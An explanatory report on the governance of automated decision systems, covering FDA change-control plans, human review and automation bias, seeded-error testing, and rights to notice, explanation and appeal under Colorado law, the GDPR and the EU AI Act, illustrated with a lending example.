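Medical device makers in the United States must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA can approve a set of future changes along with the device, and the maker can then introduce them without a new application. The FDA published recommendations on these plans for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and replaced them with a new version in August 2025.

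A plan has three parts. The first describes each change. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including unintended bias. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the latest one, using data that represent the intended patients in characteristics such as race, sex and age. If a change fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. A maker that departs from its plan may face seizure of the device or a court order.

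Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the original targets for overall performance, and the maker had to confirm before release that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. Plans don't have to be this strict about subgroups, because the FDA asks makers which subgroups they will test but lets them propose the limits.

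Supporters of the plans argue that repeated applications would delay useful improvements. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, makes this case for surgical software. Critics reply that the plans are too narrow. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* objects that the plans cover only changes a maker can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative devices often cannot predict changes that early.

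The plans also depend on someone noticing that a device needs an update. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing devices that use machine learning, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 such devices by June 2026, and makers generally lock them after authorisation. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because it is not a reportable event.

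The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk systems, including credit models. A provider that describes future changes in its initial assessment can make them without a new assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider that writes only "periodic retraining on customer data" cannot yet be sure this is enough.

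## Human oversight of individual decisions

A model that passes every release test will still get some cases wrong, so many operators have a person check its outputs before they take effect. How well this works depends on what that person can see and do, and on how much they rely on the system.

### Advice, approval and intervention

| Arrangement | At the lender | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
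| Advice | a loan officer decides, with the score on screen | the score sways the officer's own judgement |
| Approval | the system decides, but nothing happens until an officer signs | officers with many cases sign without reading |
| Intervention | decisions take effect unless an officer stops one | officers see few cases and may notice a mistake too late |

With advice and approval, a human takes part in every decision, which engineers call having a "human in the loop". With intervention, the human is "on the loop" and supervises, stepping in only when needed. Utah's prescribing pilot begins with approval of every prescription and later moves to checks after the fact.

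A system that only gives advice can come close to automating decisions if staff usually follow it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of Durham police in England, who used software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers formally made the decisions, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to oversee the system as if it made the decisions.

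### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that the model lacks. A loan officer who sees only the model's inputs may spot an impossible income, but has little basis for predicting repayment better than the model. An officer who phones the applicant might learn that they missed payments only while in hospital. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is particularly necessary in ambiguous cases.

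Reviewers also need time. If each file takes ten minutes to check, the lender's 4,000 monthly applications take 667 hours, enough full-time work for four or five officers. Two officers would have about four and a half minutes per file. But more time may not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation in pathology, cites some research in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and some in which it made them rely less.

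Reviewers must also have the authority to disagree with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers formally had the power to change a person's category, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes heavy workloads, little training and local managers who discouraged or prohibited changes.

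Finally, reviewers must be able to disagree with the system without being worse off for it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory override the system, but management set targets for the number of notices. A lender can unintentionally create similar pressure. If an officer approves an applicant the model refused and that person defaults, the loss is recorded under the officer's name, whereas nobody finds out when an officer confirms a wrong refusal. Officers who want to avoid trouble therefore have a reason to confirm refusals.

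### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume people can provide this oversight effectively, while the evidence suggests they mostly can't. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, which leads people to follow wrong advice and miss problems the system did not flag. When people override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

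Green adds that an oversight rule that doesn't work can be worse than no rule. An agency that can point to a human reviewer finds it easier to justify a faulty algorithm, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial-recognition match, and officials blamed the detective work. Green would instead require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit the evidence to public review.

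One objection to the evidence of automation bias is that much of it comes from people with no reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work.

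Human oversight may also have value apart from accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links oversight to fairness, understood as accountability and empathy. A person can understand what being refused a car loan means to an applicant, and can be asked to defend the refusal. But this is a better argument for having a person reconsider complaints than for having one approve hundreds of files a week.

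### Evidence from professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums for pay or decided how much borrowed money to return, and participants earned more if they chose well. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

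Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They chose the applicant the AI graded higher only about 55% of the time, even when the two grades were far apart. Yet the discriminatory AI still shifted their choices from somewhat favouring women, as they had without AI, to favouring men. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but a bias over nationality remained. Participants' overrides did not remove the discrimination, and most participants would have earned more by always following the AI.

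Reviewers in this experiment had no information that the AI lacked. Results were much better in a child protection trial where reviewers had extra information. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of social workers in an American county who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In a random selection of 4,681 cases, some teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would later go into foster care. The algorithm used past welfare records, while the teams also had the new allegation and could discuss it.

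Children whose teams had access to the score were admitted to hospital for injuries 21% less often than children in the control group, although the overall rate of investigation was the same. Teams with the score also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, with no detectable increase in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, and the reductions in harm gaps between groups were not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to model this comparison because the law did not allow them to let the algorithm decide.

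The trial is evidence against Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms well, at least in one case where the advice was well designed. It does not justify a rule that merely requires a person's signature. Green wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence first.

Recruitment provides evidence on whether people correct an AI's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters could check or skip a list of AI recommendations before searching the database themselves. The study measured the ratio of women's selection rate to men's.

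| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list, all their choices | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, choices from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, choices from their own later search | 0.876 |

Recruiters corrected part of the AI's bias when they chose from its list, but the ratio was higher for candidates they found themselves. A reviewer who can only accept or reject recommendations cannot add someone the system left out. The comparison was not randomised, because recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, and they may have used it more for certain kinds of job. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired.

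Overrides can hurt particular groups too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of sentencing in which a convicted person's race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice, and Black people received longer sentences. But the review cites another study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. An operator therefore needs to examine overrides by reviewer as well as by group.

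### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining an AI's recommendations improves human oversight. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The EDPS describes a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, who made worse choices when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations.

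According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A loan officer can check an explanation such as "three missed payments since June" in a minute if it links to the credit file. An explanation such as "employment pattern lowered the score" may sound convincing even though it gives the officer nothing to check.

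Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, though it takes longer. The lender could do this for a random tenth of cases and see how often the score changes an officer's mind. The lender should also make it as easy to disagree with a recommendation as to agree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An officer who can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a page to override it will probably override less often.

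### Measuring oversight with seeded errors

An operator can measure oversight with four figures: the override rate, the share of overrides that are correct, the time spent on each case, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Airports already use planted errors. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught them.

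The lender can copy old applications, add one of the faults from its stress tests to each copy, and mix the copies into the officers' queue. Officers should know that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones they are, and the lender must remove the test cases before it sends out money or letters. Test cases should also be fairly rare, because officers who expect a fault in every third file will look harder than usual.

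Suppose officers must approve every output, and in one month they override 80 of 4,000, or 2%. They catch 15 of 100 errors planted to test them. A senior officer rechecks all 80 overrides and finds that 30 corrected a mistake and 50 replaced a sound decision with an unsound one.

If officers catch real mistakes at the same 15% rate, the 30 they corrected imply about 200 in total, so about 170 got through. The catch rate has a margin of error of 7 percentage points either way, so the total could be anywhere from about 140 to 375. Whatever the catch rate, officers removed 30 mistakes and added 50, so the lender made 20 more mistakes than it would have made without the overrides. The officers both accepted wrong advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls over-reliance, and rejected right advice, which it calls under-reliance.

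The time loan officers spend on each case helps to explain why they miss faults. If they typically spend 50 seconds on a file, the lender needs more officers or fewer cases that require approval. If they spend ten minutes and still miss most faults, the lender should look at their training and at what the screen shows them.

The 2% override rate could not have revealed any of this, because very different reviewers can produce it.

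| Reviewers | Mistakes in 4,000 outputs | Mistakes caught | Sound outputs changed | Override rate | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officers with a good system | 80 | 78 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| The lender's officers | 200 | 30 | 50 | 2% | 220 |
| Officers who override at random | 800 | 16 | 64 | 2% | 848 |

Figures from deployed systems need the same caution. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system is good or that officers don't question it. A high override rate proves little either. In the hiring and lending experiment, participants often rejected the AI's choice but were still influenced by its bias.

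The lender should also break down overrides by group and direction. Suppose 54 of the 80 overrides turn a refusal into an approval, 46 in group A and 8 in group B. In a typical month the model refuses 768 people in group A and 397 in group B, so officers reverse 6% of refusals in group A but only 2% in group B. A test of the model alone would not show this gap, because the officers create it.

Seeded cases test only whether officers catch faults that a careful person could find in the file. To learn whether officers predict repayment better than the model, the lender can track the loans they approved against the model's recommendation. But when officers refuse applicants the model would have approved, the lender never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

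### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

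The Article sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers should catch. The lender's officers could have a training certificate, an override button and a stop button, and still catch 15% of errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Seeding errors is a fairly cheap way to run such an experiment in lending, but it is harder in hiring, where people may disagree about who the best candidate was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without a stable right answer, it is hard to show that automation bias unduly influenced a reviewer.

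### Whether a signature settles responsibility

A reviewer's signature gives a regulator a named person to question, and a reviewer who expects questions may read more carefully. But the signature proves only that the reviewer approved the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter test. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it.

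The loan officer's signature on the bad loan in the earlier example fails this test because the officer had no sign of a problem. Treating the signature as an answer would make the officer a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

Suppose instead that the screen had shown a warning, the officer had ten minutes and no quota, and colleagues regularly overrode the system without trouble. The officer could then fairly be held partly responsible for ignoring the warning, though the engineer who left the fault in place would still be accountable for it. An investigator needs a record of what the screen showed, how long the officer had, and what happened to officers who disagreed with the system to tell these cases apart.

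## Notice, explanation and appeal

A reviewer who checks decisions before they take effect will miss some mistakes, and often only the affected person can spot them afterwards. Suppose the lender refuses a car loan to Dana, a warehouse worker in group B. Her credit file wrongly includes two missed card payments by someone with a similar name. The model gives her a 74% chance of repaying, below the 80% cut-off, and the loan officer sees nothing odd in the file. With the right records, the model would have given her an 84% chance.

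To get the loan, Dana has to get through six steps.

| Step | What Dana needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | to know that a model scored her | the lender mentions it only in its terms and conditions |
| Reasons | the facts that lowered her score | the letter refers to "lending standards" |
| Access | the records the lender used, and their source | the lender and its supplier each send her to the other |
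| Correction | the right records, at the bureau and at the lender | the bureau fixes its file after the lender has closed the case |
| Review | a person who can change the result | the same officer rereads the same screen |
| Remedy | the loan, on the terms she should have had | the lender apologises and asks her to apply again |

Losses compound from step to step. If 80% of people with a good case get through each of the six steps, only 26% get through all of them.

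### What a useful reason contains

American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application and either state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender violates the rule if it says only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. Even specific reasons can vary widely in how much they help applicants.

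| Reason in the letter | What Dana can do with it |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending standards." | nothing |
| "Missed payments and high card debt." | guess which payments the lender means |
| "The credit bureau reported missed payments in March and April on a card ending 4821. Without them you would have scored 84. We approve from 80." | see that the card isn't hers, and dispute it |

The last version gives the fact, its source, its effect on the score and the cut-off. A long list would make this information hard to find, and the official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

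The lender can find the main reasons by replacing one input at a time with a typical value and recalculating the score. Changing Dana's missed payments to zero adds 10 points, changing her card debt to an average amount adds 4, and changing her time in her job to a typical length adds 2. The ranking depends partly on what counts as typical, because Dana's debt might be high compared with that of all approved borrowers but ordinary compared with that of borrowers who narrowly qualified. The lender should therefore choose the typical values in advance, and recalculate the score with the version of the model that made the decision.

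People seem to value explanations and appeals separately. In a 2023 experiment by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people judged hypothetical loan decisions. Explanations made them feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement. Some participants found the information overwhelming. The experiment measured how fair a process seemed, and a process can seem fair even when it refuses loans to the wrong people.

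### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example, "we would have approved you if your card debt had been $3,000 lower". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed these explanations in 2017 as a way to explain decisions to people without describing the model's internal workings. Algorithmic recourse is narrower, limited to changes the person can make.

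Suppose now that the missed payments really were Dana's. To advise her, the lender solves an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 80% and x′ in A

Here x is Dana's application, x′ is a changed version of it, f is the model's score, and A is the set of changes she can make. The cost is an estimate of how hard each change would be. Dana needs six more points. The lender estimates the following for applications close to hers:

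| Change | Amount that adds one point | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off card debt | $500 | 1 |
| Stay longer in the same job | 2 months | 2 |
| Earn more | $100 a month | 3 |

The least burdensome option is for Dana to pay off $3,000, which has a burden of 6. If she can spare only $2,000, she gains four points and still needs two more, so the best advice becomes to pay off $2,000 and wait four months, which has a burden of 8.

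The costs are the lender's guesses, and they will be badly wrong for some people. Someone who cares for a parent may be unable to work longer hours. Changes can also affect each other. Dana could earn $600 more a month by moving to another warehouse, and the raise would add six points to her score. But she would lose nine points because her time in her job would go from 18 months back to zero, so her score would fall to 71%.

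An optimiser can also find changes that raise the score without making repayment more likely. If people who apply at night default more often, the advice that takes the least effort to follow might be to reapply in the morning. This is useless as financial advice, but the lender can learn from it that its model relies on a poor input.

Many refused applicants have no realistic route to approval. In its original test, the lender refused 992 people in group B, of whom only 128 scored between 70% and 80%. Someone who scored 40% might have to pay off $20,000 of debt, and the lender would do better to tell them that no small change will help.

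The advice can also become outdated if the lender retrains its model. Suppose this happens during the ten months Dana spends paying off $3,000. She now has to pay off $750 to gain a point, so she gains only four points, scores 78% and is refused again. The lender could have told her to aim for 83%, which would have covered this update but required her to pay off another $1,500. Nobody could have known beforehand that a three-point margin would be enough.

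A better answer is for the lender to honour its advice for a fixed period, such as a year. At a 78% chance of repayment, and with the earlier costs of four units for a default and one for a missed good loan, approving Dana costs the lender 0.88 units on average and refusing her costs 0.78, so keeping the promise costs an average of 0.1 units. The lender would need an exception for a serious change in her circumstances, such as losing her job, and should state it in the original letter.

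### Correction, review and remedy

If the missed payments are not Dana's, she needs her credit report corrected, not financial advice. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to ask for a free copy, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

A month is a long time for someone who needs a car to get to work. The lender can keep the application open, accept a letter from the card company as evidence and rerun the model without the payments. It should still tell the bureau, or the next lender will receive the same wrong file.

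Some appeals dispute a judgement rather than a fact. For example, Dana may have missed two payments while she was in hospital. A different officer should hear these appeals and read the applicant's evidence before seeing the model's score, to limit over-reliance on the score. The officer also needs a deadline and the power to overrule the model and approve a loan.

Reviewing appeals takes less work than lenders may fear. The lender refuses about 1,165 people in a typical month. If 3% of them appeal and each case takes an hour, the reviews take about 35 hours. If 30% appeal, they take about 350 hours, which is the work of about two full-time reviewers.

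If Dana wins her appeal, the lender should put her where she would have been without the mistake by offering her the loan at the rate she would have got then. If she has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, the lender could offer to take over that loan. It should also look for other applicants whose files the bureau mixed up, most of whom will not have appealed.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, signed in May 2026, makes most of these steps legal duties for decisions made from January 1, 2027. It applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but only when a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law would cover Dana's refusal even though a loan officer signed it. It can also cover a loan offer on much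 worse terms than similar customers get.

| Stage | The operator's duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | give clear notice that it uses such a system | a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Within 30 days of an adverse decision | describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information and use the rights below | the operator can withhold trade secrets if it says so |
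| On request | explain how to obtain and correct personal data | opinions, predictions and scores are exempt |
| On request | offer human review and reconsideration | only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

Dana could therefore correct the missed payments but not the 74% the model calculated from them. She would need the human review to get the decision changed. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not accept the system's output by default.

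The bill does not define "commercially reasonable". A lender would struggle to argue that 35 hours a month is unreasonable, but a company that screens a million job applications might argue that it cannot review every rejection, so the operators that reject the most people could end up offering the least review.

The attorney general has to specify the details by January 1. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the letter to give specific principal reasons, not just refer to internal policies. If a risk score was a principal reason, the operator would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. The operator would also have to identify any fact that led to an automatic refusal and any inference it drew about the person. An operator that cannot explain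 how its system influenced a decision would break the rule, so operators would have a strong reason not to buy a model that nobody can explain.

However, the draft accepts some reasons that explain fairly little. For example, it counts the applicant's credit score and length of employment as a sufficient reason. A letter that gave only this reason would not tell Dana about the missed payments, so she would have to find them in her credit report.

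For loans, federal law would still govern much of the letter. According to the Colorado Department of Law, a lender that sends the federal notice only has to add instructions for getting more information about the system and using the Colorado rights. But the full Colorado notice would apply to some decisions that federal notices don't cover. The draft's example is a bank that sends a card debt to collections because a system predicts that the customer won't pay.

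The department revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Business groups wanted a looser version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to disclosing scores, arguing that they might help people reverse-engineer a model or commit fraud. The revised draft would also make operators name each data source, including those behind a data broker, but the Chamber wanted them to disclose only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies". A category would not tell Dana which bureau had the wrong file. Her lender certainly knows which bureau it paid, though tracing data through several brokers may well be hard.

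The two sides also disagree about when a system has influenced a decision. The revised draft presumes influence if a person reviewed the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw replies that a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently, so a match does not show that the output influenced the decision. The objection is fair, but an outsider cannot tell an independent reviewer from one who simply accepts the output, and the operator holds the evidence that could distinguish them. The operator can rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer examined substantial other information. The law firm Seyfarth notes that organisations may have to keep evidence of such independent judgement.

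Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must first give the operator 60 days to fix a violation that seems fixable, unless it was knowing or repeated. This 60-day requirement expires in 2030. If the lender ignores Dana's request for a review, she can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under this law, though she could still sue for discrimination under older laws. Even if the attorney general notifies the lender promptly, Dana might not get an answer until after she has bought the car with a more expensive loan.

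The bill's first-year budget is $46,190, which assumes an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's staff have said they will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but complains that this promise is too vague for businesses to rely on. This focus suggests that a single ignored appeal from a refused applicant is unlikely to lead to a case.

### Supporters and critics of the change

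The bill replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. That law would have given suppliers and operators a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and required operators to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. The new law drops these duties and concentrates on what operators tell people after a decision.

Davis Wright Tremaine report that Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law while warning that it created a "complex compliance regime". A working group he convened agreed unanimously on the replacement, which passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to Lieberman's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Lieberman, a lawyer who advises businesses, calls the old law among the most burdensome in the country and the new one "softer but not toothless". PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than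 Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of attention from the technology to its outcomes.

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the bill removes important safety and testing requirements, gives individuals no right to sue over violations, and exempts many of the organisations likely to use these systems. For instance, most health-care providers are exempt for decisions about care, and insurers that follow the state's separate insurance rules count as compliant. In October EPIC and two other groups called the draft rules a positive step but said that operators could still use some of them to avoid responsibility.

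Supporters are right that a specific reason might get Dana her loan, while an impact assessment kept on file would not have. But individual rights cannot replace group testing. Dana's letter would not reveal that the lender refuses 18% of creditworthy applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A. The 2024 law would have required the lender to look for that gap. The new law relies on discrimination lawsuits to address it, and these need evidence that applicants rarely have.

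The change may also affect xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 law. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine reported a court order that barred enforcement of that law or its replacement for violations committed up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. EPIC pointed out that the replacement removed many of the disputed provisions, which could leave xAI with little to challenge.

California's rules start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they generally let people either opt out of an automated decision beforehand or appeal to a person afterwards. They apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement. If a loan officer understands the score, examines the other evidence and has the authority to disagree, California's rules would not cover the decision, but Colorado's still might.

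### European rights to explanation

In the European Union, Dana's main rights would come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

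A credit bureau can weaken these rights by claiming that it only calculates scores and that the bank makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau could refuse to explain the score because it made no decision, and the bank would be unable to explain it.

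In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides what the customer can see.

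Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right can apply even if a person, such as a loan officer, made the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

| | Colorado | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies when | the output materially influences the decision | the system effectively decides alone | the decision rests on a high-risk system's output |
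| Human review | if commercially reasonable | yes, for decisions under a contract or consent | no separate right |
| Individual can sue under it | no | yes | depends on national law |
| Start | January 1, 2027 | May 25, 2018 | probably December 2, 2027 for credit |

The last date is uncertain because Article 86 depends on the definition of high-risk systems, and the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for those systems. A European lender should not wait for that date, since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling already applies to fully automated refusals.

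### Where legal challenges fail

A person can understand a decision and still be unable to prove that it is wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) distinguishes five obstacles to getting a wrong decision corrected. People may get no explanation, or get one without the evidence to test it. If they have evidence, they may have no forum that will hear them, or only one without clear standards. Even if they win, nothing may be corrected. Laws on explanation mostly address the first obstacle.

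To see which obstacles matter in practice, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. The table shows the 120 that had ended. Success includes settlements of at least $50,000 and formal findings by regulators.

| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
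| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference once people had evidence. Four people or groups received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost. The only success without evidence followed public outcry over mass account lockouts at California's unemployment agency.

These figures do not show that giving people evidence would make them win. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and that a strong case may lead to both access to evidence and a good result. The coding adds to this problem because, when access was unclear, Stewart counted it as partial if the claimants could make specific, testable claims, which is easier with a strong case. One person coded all the cases, and only 11 of the completed cases involved no access.

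The six failures with full access are also less informative than they appear. All were lawsuits against online platforms, and Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But in one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court ruled for Twitter under an anti-terrorism law, not Section 230. That case also ended before the plaintiffs could demand documents from the company, so they do not seem to have had full access.

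People can sometimes find evidence of unfair treatment by changing one input and comparing the results. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle claims by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software rejected older applicants. According to the agency's complaint, one applicant discovered this by applying again with a later birth date and getting an interview. The company denied wrongdoing, so this remains an allegation.

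Stewart proposes making such tests a right. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the system and could try up to 50 changed versions of their application. If an irrelevant change reversed the decision, the operator would have to justify the difference. For example, Dana could remove the missed payments and see her score rise from 74% to 84%.

Fifty queries would reveal little about the whole model, although a group of applicants could pool their results. An operator could make the test copy behave better than the real system, as some carmakers did in emissions tests, so regulators would need to compare the two. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary applicants would use the tool well. The lender could try a modest version now by letting an appeals officer rerun the model with a few changes the applicant requests.

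### Why reversal rates mislead

Operators often report the share of appeals that succeed. In its original test, the lender refused 992 people in group B, 216 of them wrongly. If 30 of the 992 appeal and only the 20 who would have repaid win, the reversal rate is 67%.

The people who appeal are not typical of everyone the lender refuses, so the results of appeals can mislead both critics and the lender. A critic might conclude that two-thirds of the refusals were wrong, when the true share is 22%. The lender might conclude that its appeals process works well, when it has corrected 9% of the wrong refusals and left 196 in place.

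The rate can even fall when the process improves.

| Appeals process | Appeals | Successful | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | 30 | 20 | 67% | 196 |
| One that is much easier to use | 300 | 100 | 33% | 116 |
| One that rejects almost everyone | 30 | 3 | 10% | 213 |

To find errors that nobody appeals, the lender has to check unappealed refusals itself. If it checked a random 200 of the 962, it would expect to find about 41 wrong ones. Allowing for chance, finding 41 would suggest that between about 150 and 245 of the 962 were wrong. This assumes that the checkers can tell who would have repaid. In practice they would find mistakes like the one in Dana's file but miss many people whose records are accurate but who would still have repaid. The lender can estimate the number of such people from the refused applicants whom it approves at random for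 monitoring.

A reversal on appeal does not prove that the first decision was wrong. The applicant may have supplied new information, or the reviewer may have been generous. Tracking repayment on loans granted after an appeal would help to show which explanation is right.

Private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed fewer than one denial in ten. The high reversal rate is a good reason to examine the denials that were not appealed, but it does not show how many of them were wrong. The figures also combine decisions by people and by software, so they are not an error rate for AI.

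Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that a tool called nH Predict led the insurer to cut off nursing care too early. They put the tool's error rate at 90%, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, the 90% rate is based on about one patient in 500. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge let some of the families' contract claims continue but did not decide whether the tool was inaccurate.

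The lender should therefore publish the number of refusals and appeals, the reversal rate and the results of its random checks, all broken down by group. Suppose 192 people in group A appeal and 128 win, which is again a reversal rate of 67%. These appeals correct 20% of the wrong refusals in group A, compared with 9% in group B. After appeals, the lender has approved 92% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 83.7% in group B. The gap in approval rates has grown from 8 points to 8.3, even though the lender treated appeals from both groups equally well.

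## Collecting user feedback and complaints

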